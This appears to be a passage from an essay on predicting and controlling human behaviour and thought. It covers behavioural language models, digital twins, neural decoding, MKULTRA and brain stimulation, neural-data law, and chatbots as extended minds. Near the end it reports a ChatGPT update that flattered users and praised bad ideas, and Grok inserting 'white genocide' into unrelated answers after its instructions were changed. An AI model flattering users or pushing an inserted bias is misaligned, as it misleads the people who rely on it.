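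The team tested Centaur on participants it had held back from training. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also still predicted choices better when the team changed the story around a task or added a third slot machine.

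Predicting one choice at a time is a fairly easy test, though. Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after fifty rounds they swap. People notice and change machines within several rounds. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right in most rounds and wrong at the switch, and if it plays by itself it may never switch. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play this game alone, and in some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model did. Binz's team had also run Centaur alone, on other tasks, and found that it behaved much like people. In one of those tasks, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova's group could not reproduce that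 pattern with Centaur.

Another test suggests where some of the accuracy comes from. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), a team at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J".

Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four, although a model that obeyed the order would have answered "J" every time. It evidently relied partly on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. It did better with the true instructions, so it used those too. O'Grady (2025) reports other complaints, including that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and responds at superhuman speed. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

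These are serious faults in a theory of the mind. Someone who wants to control people doesn't need a theory, but does need to know when those people are about to change their behaviour. A government gains little from a forecast that a quiet town will probably stay quiet tomorrow, and a model that relies on people repeating their past behaviour is least reliable when the town stops being quiet.

### Simulating particular people

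The other main method leaves the language model unchanged, gives it a long description of one person and tells it to answer as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. The table gives the share of questions each method got right from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

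| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% |

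Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers, which is impressive for a model that had never seen anyone's answers to the questions.

In the money games, however, the fullest simulations did no better than simpler methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, they missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. Park's team suggests that interviews reveal the values people profess but not how they act when money is at stake. The simulated people also played more rationally than the real ones.

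A group based at Columbia University got much weaker results for individuals. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 Americans so researchers could build a "digital twin" of each person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the answer scale and subtracting the result from 1. The twins scored 0.748, simulations from demographics alone 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

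The extra data did help rank people. The twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, against 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy does not. In their example, two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 also miss each by one point, but put the two people in the right order.

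The two projects probably got different results largely because they asked different kinds of questions. Park's team removed questions that the interviews had asked directly, but by its own count the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and contained enough to infer it for about four in ten more. The Columbia studies gave people tasks less closely related to what they had already told the researchers. Peng's team also tried newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but never got the average correlation above 0.232. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise found that twins can reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differ from the average.

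A correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual scores can still be worth money. If a trait follows a bell curve and an advertiser contacts the tenth of people whom the model ranks highest, about 17% of them will be in the actual top tenth, compared with 10% in a random draw. That improvement could cover the cost of a mailing, but if police used the same method to pick out dissidents, they would be wrong about five times in six.

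### Individuals and crowds

Forecasting a crowd can be much easier than forecasting its members, as Dubarle's bread sales showed. Suppose each of a million people has a 60% chance of voting yes, and a forecaster has estimated that chance correctly. The best guess for any one person is yes, and it will be wrong four times in ten. But for the whole crowd, the forecaster can expect 600,000 yes votes, with a standard error of √(1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 490 votes (0.05 percentage points). That forecast will usually be within a thousand votes of the true number.

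This works only if the errors are independent, so that they mostly cancel out. If the method overstates everybody's chance by three points, the forecast is 30,000 votes too high, and it would still be three points too high with ten million people. People also change their minds together, for example when they hear the same news. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the yes share among n people is √(0.24 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]). With ρ at 0.01, the standard error is about 4.9 points, and a larger crowd hardly reduces it.

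Simulated people share errors because one language model produces all of their answers. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested this for Verasight, a survey company with an interest in the result. Their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 would have cut the error by about two-thirds if their errors had been independent, but it only fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. Size alone is therefore little reason to be impressed by projects such as *S$^2$-MAS* (2026), which offers 500 million simulated personas.

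The models also lose much of the variety within groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers almost universal. This is probably because a model asked to play one member of a group gives the group's most typical answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, simulating the members one by one can show nearly everyone in the first group supporting it and almost no one in the second. Asking the model directly for the overall result may work better than simulating individuals. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test on 996 Americans in which simulating people from their demographics tripled the error compared with asking directly.

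Models built for populations do modestly better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of respondents who would have to switch answers for the forecast to match the real survey. On questions held back from training, its model had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole. The model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. On new kinds of question, the general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower error, at 3.3% against 4.7%. The specialised model runs on a laptop and needs no records of individuals, so this sort of forecasting is unlikely to remain exclusive to one government or company.

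*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven tests on nine language models and found that success on one test did not carry over to the others. The models often answered too consistently, and more detailed profiles of respondents improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. The lead author's company sells synthetic research, which makes these findings more credible than they would be from a competitor.

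### Predicting how lives turn out

Survey answers are easier to predict than what will happen to someone years later. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had data on over 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The score was R², the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everybody. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, and a simple model with four variables did almost as well.

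More data has since improved predictions of some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model on Danish registers that record the jobs, incomes and medical visits of millions of people, and predicted early deaths better than earlier methods. But Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the American study and concluded that many outcomes will stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex models. Some of the error arises because a model has too few cases to learn from, which more data can fix. The rest comes from things that nobody recorded or that happened after the forecast. A state could reduce this error by recording more of people's lives, but it could not record future events such as car accidents in advance.

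### When people find out, and when the forecaster acts

The public learned about Simulmatics only after Kennedy had won, so voters could not react to its forecasts during the campaign. According to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*, the response was then almost universal condemnation, partly because the company had sorted people into categories as if they were things. Such anger can drive away a forecaster's customers or lead to new laws, but people become harder to predict only if they behave differently or supply misleading data. They may not bother when little is at stake. In one of the Columbia studies, real people were less likely than their twins to choose what they watched online strategically, to influence later recommendations. People who fear arrest have a much stronger reason to mislead a forecaster.

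Acting on a forecast can also distort the data used to train the next one. Huxiu reports that Simile has built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to help get patients to take their medicine. As an invented example, suppose a pharmacy's model finds 1,000 patients who each have a 70% chance of stopping their treatment, and a phone call cuts this to 40%. The pharmacy calls them all, and 400 stop instead of 700. The original forecast now looks much too high. If the pharmacy retrains its model on these records without noting who got a call, the model will give similar patients a 40% chance of stopping. The pharmacy may then decide that these patients don't need calls, and 700 in every 1,000 will stop.

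A government that arrests people before a predicted protest has the same difficulty. If no protest follows, either the arrests worked or the forecast was wrong, and the government cannot tell which from its records. It could find out by choosing some of the flagged people at random and not arresting them, but a nervous regime is unlikely to try that.

### Knowing what would change the outcome

Even a perfect forecast of what people will do does not show how to change their behaviour. For example, a campaign may be deciding which of three supporters to visit before an election. The first has a 95% chance of voting, with or without a visit. The second has a 50% chance, which a visit would raise to 65%. The third also has a 50% chance, but finds canvassers irritating, so a visit would lower it to 45%. A model that forecasts turnout ranks the first supporter highest and the other two equally,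 although only the second is worth visiting. The campaign needs to estimate how much a visit changes each person's chance of voting, which usually means visiting some people at random and comparing their turnout with that of the rest.

Robert Kennedy's question about religion was of this kind, since he wanted to know what would happen if his brother spoke out. Surveys from earlier elections could show how Catholics and Protestants had voted, but not how they would respond to a speech no candidate had yet given.

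Language models can now answer some of these questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the material. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Many of the studies had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation cannot fully explain this accuracy.

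The models tend to exaggerate the size of effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, even the best-informed simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, though the simulated and real sizes correlated at 0.92. Exaggeration matters less to a propagandist than to a scientist, because a propagandist choosing among ten messages only needs to know which works best. These results are the strongest evidence so far that behavioural models could help steer what people do as well as forecast it.

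This evidence is still about average survey answers, mostly to familiar kinds of question. Peng and colleagues tested their twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with the option already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. A government with a new way of influencing people would still have to try it on some of them to find out whether it worked.

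## Reading and altering the brain

A behavioural model cannot reliably infer a secret that has left no trace in what someone has said or done. Neural decoding could in principle do better, because it works from recorded brain activity. Its greatest successes so far have been with paralysed people who want to communicate. To use it for social control, a government would have to make it work on unwilling people.

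### From a recording to words

To decode language from brain activity, researchers record a person's brain while the person hears, reads or tries to say known words. They train a model to link the recordings to the words, then apply it to new recordings, usually from the same person. The output can look like a transcript even when it isn't one. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between picking the right item from a list, recovering the exact words, and recovering only the meaning.

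UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023) describes the best-known decoder of meaning. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues had volunteers listen to hours of podcasts in a scanner that tracks blood flow. Blood flow changes so slowly that a single image can reflect more than twenty words, so the team tested possible words against the recording. A language model suggested next words, a second model predicted the brain activity each would cause, and the program kept those that best fitted the recording. In symbols, it searched for the words w that maximise P(r | w) × P(w), where r is the recording, P(r | w) measures how well the words account for it, and P(w) measures how plausible they are as English.

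The text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. "I don't have my driver's license yet" came out as "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." The word error rate was 92–94%, which The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives for comparison with newer systems.

The volunteers also silently imagined telling one of five short stories. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output, though picking one story out of five is much easier than transcribing a thought. PsyPost's *Mind captioning* describes a similar method for thoughts that need not be in words. It was trained on scans of people watching silent videos, and it produces written descriptions of clips they are watching or remembering.

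### Sensors outside the skull

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity on the scalp. Both track brain activity much faster than measurements of blood flow can. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used them to build Meta's Brain2Qwerty. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised sentences and typed them without seeing the result. For each keystroke, the program guesses the character from half a second of brain activity. It then revises its guesses using the whole sentence, and a language model corrects the text. On average, it got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. For the best volunteers, it got 19% wrong with MEG. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the final version of the study, which puts the average for MEG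 at 29%.

Meta announced a second version in June 2026, in *From Brain Waves to Words*. Nine volunteers each typed for ten hours, and the program no longer needed the timing of each keystroke. It got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best volunteer. *Text Without Typing* reports that the character error rate before correction by a language model fell from about 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

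The language model makes some of the remaining errors hard to spot. When one volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the program produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". When the signal is weak, P(w) in the formula above largely determines the output, which is then fluent English that has little to do with what the person typed. An interrogator using such a machine could mistake an invented sentence for a confession.

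Some decoders also perform well for reasons that have nothing to do with thoughts. In studies of heard speech, researchers often tell the program when each word begins. This reveals the word's length, which narrows down what it could be. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) tested programs that had to detect these moments from brain signals. The programs found only 61% of the word beginnings and raised many false alarms. Even a program that detected the beginnings of sentences with 90% accuracy would get more than 80% of the speech sounds wrong.

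Brain2Qwerty passes a test of this kind. When *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that kept the same timing, accuracy (with every character weighted equally) fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, where guessing would give 3.45%. The first version was therefore reading real brain activity, but mostly the activity that moves the fingers. According to *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), there is no clear way for patients who can't move their fingers to use it. For the same reason, there is no clear way to use it on a suspect who refuses to type.

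### Implants and inner speech

Electrodes inside the brain pick up far clearer signals. Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) summarises the strongest result so far, from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves that control muscles. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the region that coordinates his speech, according to UC Davis Health (2026). He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years, and communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute. In formal tests with a vocabulary of over 125,000 words, the implant decoded more than 99% of words correctly. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes another implant that decodes the finger movements a person attempts, even if they can't move their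 fingers. One user typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% wrong.

These people were trying to communicate, but Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked whether an implant could also pick up words that someone only thinks. They studied four people with implants in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Inner speech produced much the same patterns of activity there as attempted speech, but weaker. Three of the four silently spoke sentences they had seen on a screen, and a decoder with a 50-word vocabulary got 14–33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26–54% wrong for the two people tested.

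Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One woman memorised three arrows and moved a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could partly decode the sequence from her speech area while she was remembering it, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They couldn't when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she was copying a drawing of lines. Two other participants silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought freely about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, and the researchers could not recover complete, intelligible sentences.

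The team also tested ways to keep private thoughts private. A decoder for attempted speech can learn to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to use inner speech, the team added a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", that the user had to think before decoding began. In tests with one participant, the system correctly recognised whether she had thought it 98.75% of the time. These are good safeguards against accidental decoding, but somebody who controlled the computer could remove the password or retrain the decoder.

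| Method | What it decoded | Error rate | Equipment | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-flow scanner | Meaning of stories | 92–94% of words | Large scanner | Listen for hours |
| MEG, second Brain2Qwerty | Typed sentences | 39% of words | Large scanner in a shielded room | Type for ten hours |
| EEG, first Brain2Qwerty | Typed sentences | 67% of characters | Portable cap | Type |
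| Implant, attempted speech | Chosen words | Under 1% of words in tests | Brain surgery | Try to speak |
| Implant, inner speech | Sentences shown on a screen | 26–54% of words | Brain surgery | Think the sentences |

The tasks differ too much to rank the error rates strictly, but the cheapest equipment clearly performs poorly. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from 723 people and also found EEG harder to decode than MEG. An MEG scanner costs $2 million and weighs half a ton, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*.

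### Decoding somebody who refuses

Tang's team tested whether people could resist decoding. While a story played, volunteers counted in sevens, named animals, or silently told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story worked best, and resistance could make the output unusable. A decoder trained on one person failed on other people. The team concluded that decoding needed the person's cooperation, both to train the decoder and to use it.

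The first of these protections is already weaker. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) set out to train a decoder on some people and transfer it to another. According to R&D World, the later version needs about an hour with the new person, who doesn't have to understand speech. The second Brain2Qwerty also did better when it trained on all nine volunteers together than on one at a time. A government could therefore train most of a decoder on willing people and need much less data from a prisoner.

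It would still work only if the prisoner lay motionless and concentrated on something. Threats can more easily make prisoners lie motionless than concentrate, since guards can't see whether someone is silently listing animals. But guards can see when the output is gibberish, and they might punish the prisoner for it even when the machine is at fault.

### MKULTRA and Delgado's electrodes

Controlling a mind requires changing it as well as reading it. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to learn how during the Cold War, partly because it feared that communist countries already could. Its director Allen Dulles approved the MKULTRA programme in April 1953. A later director, Stansfield Turner, told a Senate hearing on 3 August 1977 that it had comprised 149 subprojects, with 185 outside researchers at 80 institutions. The research covered LSD and other drugs, hypnosis and electric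 shock. CIA officers gave LSD to unwitting strangers, and to an Army scientist, Frank Olson, who fell to his death from a hotel window days later. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whom the programme partly funded, kept patients in drugged sleep for weeks, shocked them repeatedly and played them the same recorded messages over and over.

The programme did terrible harm but found no method of control. Some of Cameron's patients lost years of memories, but the recordings did not give them new personalities. The CIA psychologist John Gittinger testified in 1977 that by the early 1960s he had concluded that no secret drug or technique for brainwashing existed. The apparent brainwashing came from isolating prisoners and keeping them under prolonged stress and interrogation. Much of the evidence is missing because the CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, and the hearing relied heavily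 on surviving financial records. But the agency's 1963 interrogation manual concentrates on isolation, fear and dependence, which suggests that the agency had found nothing better.

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, worked more directly on the brain. He implanted electrodes that he could operate by radio, and in a famous demonstration in the 1960s he stopped a charging bull by pressing a button. Delgado thought he had inhibited its aggression, but the psychologist Elliot Valenstein argued in *Brain Control* (1973) that the current had simply forced the bull to turn.

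Delgado's book, *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), contains more troubling cases. One patient could not stop his hand from closing when Delgado stimulated his brain, and said that the electricity was stronger than his will. Another turned his head and body whenever the current came on, but believed he had chosen to, and explained that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. In another experiment, a computer detected a particular rhythm in the brain of a chimpanzee called Paddy and responded to each burst with an unpleasant stimulation. Within days the rhythm had almost vanished, and Paddy had become quieter and less motivated.

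So brain stimulation could produce a movement that the person believed they had freely chosen, and an automatic system could suppress a pattern of brain activity. Yet Delgado, a strong advocate of his method, dismissed the idea that a dictator could use it to control the masses by radio, which he considered beyond the method's theoretical and practical limits. He thought stimulation could make someone more aggressive, but that the person's history would determine how they expressed the aggression.

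### What stimulation can do now

Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of well over 100,000 people, mostly to control the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The current can also alter mood and occasionally makes patients impulsive or euphoric. But doctors cannot reliably change mood as intended, even when the patient badly wants the change. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted stimulators in 90 people with severe depression and left some of the devices switched off. After six months, 20% of the patients receiving stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17% of the others. Magnetic pulses from outside the skull can make a thumb twitch and help some people with depression, but the coil that produces them has to sit close to the head, so nobody can use it on a crowd.

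No current method can implant a chosen belief or loyalty in a person. An electrode affects many neurons at once, while a belief about a political leader presumably depends on a pattern of connections that differs between brains. A controller would have to find that pattern and change it without disturbing everything else, and even finding it involves the same difficulties as mapping a brain for emulation.

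Experiments on mice suggest that the obstacle to altering memories is practical. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used genetic engineering to make the cells that were active while a mouse explored one box respond to light. They then put the mouse in a second box and gave it electric shocks while light reactivated those cells. Back in the first box, the mouse froze in fear, although nothing bad had happened to it there. The experiment changed a specific memory, but it required genetic modification and an optical fibre in the brain, and it produced a fear of a place, which is far simpler than a political opinion.

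A regime could more easily use an implant for punishment, as Delgado did with Paddy's. That would be cruel, but closer to ordinary torture than to controlling someone's beliefs, and it would require surgery on each victim.

### Laws on neural data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought one and found that the company kept his recordings on its servers. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told the authorities to review the device.

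UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent. It also covers non-neural data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states.

In the United States, at least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. These laws mainly restrict companies, so they offer little protection against the police. California's definition also leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information. A firm that infers a customer's anxiety from late-night searches does not have to treat the result as neural data, as it would if it had detected the anxiety by recording brain waves.

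### Whether brain data would add much

That exclusion leaves out what may be the easier way to find out what people think. Messages and search histories contain names, dates and plans in plain language, and a government can search millions of them at once. One MEG scanner running day and night could record about 876 people a year, at ten hours each. Covering a country of ten million in a year would take over 11,000 scanners, costing roughly $23 billion, excluding staff. Ordinary data reveal more at lower cost, which is at present a decisive objection to using scanners to watch a whole population.

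It is weaker for a single suspect. People who know that the police read their messages can keep their thoughts private by not writing them down. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) that decoding threatens even this privacy. If it worked on unwilling people, keeping quiet would no longer protect anyone, and a government could look for opponents who had never said or done anything against it. Kunz and colleagues could not read free thought, so nobody can do this yet. There is still good reason to set limits now, since decoders improve with more data and already need less cooperation than they did.

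A narrower test, which doesn't require decoding sentences, is closer to practical use. Police can show a suspect a photograph of a murder weapon and look for the EEG response that tends to occur about a third of a second after a person sees something significant to them. The response doesn't reveal why the picture mattered, and people can learn to produce it for irrelevant pictures too.

Courts may trust such tests anyway. In 2008 a judge in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé, and cited an EEG test that supposedly showed she remembered doing it. Two years later, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, India's Supreme Court ruled that the police may not force anyone to take such a test.

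## Handing thinking over to machines

Many people already type their worries and plans into a chatbot and ask it what to do, though few will ever sit in a scanner that decodes their thoughts. This is a form of cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to an outside tool. A shopping list takes over some remembering, and a calculator takes over some reasoning. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can write a letter of resignation and advise on whether to send it. If such a tool does part of a person's thinking, whoever controls the tool may control part of that thinking. Long before chatbots existed, two philosophers gave a reason to believe that a tool can literally do part of a person's thinking.

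### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) began with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape in the head takes about a second, but turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, so players often turn shapes on the screen just to see whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

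Clark and Chalmers then made a bolder claim, that a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the brain. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her. Otto's notebook does the same job for him, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that he also had the belief before he looked. They then imagined a twin whose body and brain match Otto's exactly, but whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and they concluded that he and Otto have different beliefs even though their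 brains are identical.

Four features make the notebook a strong case. When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. He can find the information easily, and he trusts it as soon as he reads it. He also wrote down each fact because he had consciously accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief needs this last feature.

### Who can change the notebook

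The political argument adds two premises to theirs:

1. A tool that does the work of memory or reasoning for someone, as Otto's notebook does, is part of that person's mind.
2. Many people use digital tools in this way.
3. Somebody else can alter those tools without the user noticing.
4. Therefore, somebody else can alter part of the user's mind.

A paper notebook fits the first premise best and the third worst. A forger would have to get hold of the notebook, imitate Otto's handwriting, and start again for the next victim. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a forged entry, but left the question open. If beliefs require past acceptance, Otto would not believe the entry, because he never accepted it, but he would still follow it to the wrong street.

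The second premise fails for a search engine, because people usually compare several results and have never accepted most of what the engine can find. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would generally fail their tests unless the user was unusually reliant and trusting. The search company can still mislead far more people than the forger can, because it can change its rankings for everybody at once and few users would know.

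An assistant that its maker updates remotely is a harder case. In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, Otto's nephew buys him a laptop to replace his notebook and installs a program to search it. The entries are still Otto's, but he now finds them with software that somebody else chose. A chatbot goes further because it writes a new answer each time, so nobody can have accepted that answer in advance. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's claim about processing from their more contentious claim about beliefs. The claim about processing fits the chatbot much better, since the chatbot works things out for its users, some of whom act on the results without checking. The chatbot's maker can change how it does this for hundreds of millions of people overnight.

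In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The next month somebody changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised. Users noticed both changes quickly because they were crude. They would find it much harder to detect a slight bias in how an assistant described a strike or a new tax, since its answers vary anyway and most users have no older version to compare them with. If a model runs on the user's own computer, its maker can build in a bias before releasing it but cannot change it afterwards.

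### Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind

Clark and Chalmers answered several objections. They replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, just as somebody could steal Otto's notebook. The robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed, much as Otto looks at his notes, and we would still call them memories. These replies show that no single difference of this kind rules out the notebook as part of Otto's memory.

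Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be connected to a thinking process without being part of it. A pianist needs the piano throughout a performance, but the piano is not part of the pianist. They also argue that marks on paper have meaning only because people interpret them, while brain states have meaning in their own right. Clark and Chalmers can reply that the notebook counts because of the job it does, not merely because Otto is connected to it. The dispute then depends on how closely that job has to match the job of memory. Robert Rupert points out that human memory has peculiarities that a notebook lacks, such as old associations interfering with learning new ones. In his view, Otto has an ordinary mind that makes heavy use of a notebook. Gertler avoids Clark and Chalmers's conclusion more drastically, by denying that stored beliefs, even Inga's, are part of the mind.

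Rupert's account explains everything Otto does without changing what we mean by a mind, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the political worry does not depend on the first premise. These critics can all accept that if Otto acts on whatever he reads in the notebook, anyone who rewrites it can change what he does, wherever we think his beliefs are.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. On that view, burning Otto's notebook is closer to injuring his brain than to stealing his property, and there would be reason to extend laws that protect the brain, such as Chile's, to some AI assistants.

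### What offloading does to learning

The best-known study of offloading thinking to chatbots is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. After three sessions, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-tool groups returned for a fourth, in which they swapped conditions. Kosmyna's team reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and were worst at quoting them. Some of these effects persisted when they wrote without ChatGPT.

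Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculated that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also criticised the brain results because Kosmyna's team counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, which does not show how active either group's brains were overall. In one frequency band, the count was higher for the ChatGPT users. The search-engine group quoted their essays as well as the unaided group did, so using an outside tool did not by itself impair recall. The study supports the unsurprising conclusion that people remember less of a text they did not write, but it does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain.

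A more direct way to measure learning is to test people after taking the AI away. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without a chatbot. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

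Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
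| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions. The experiment was also short and tested whether people gained a new skill, rather than whether they lost one they already had.

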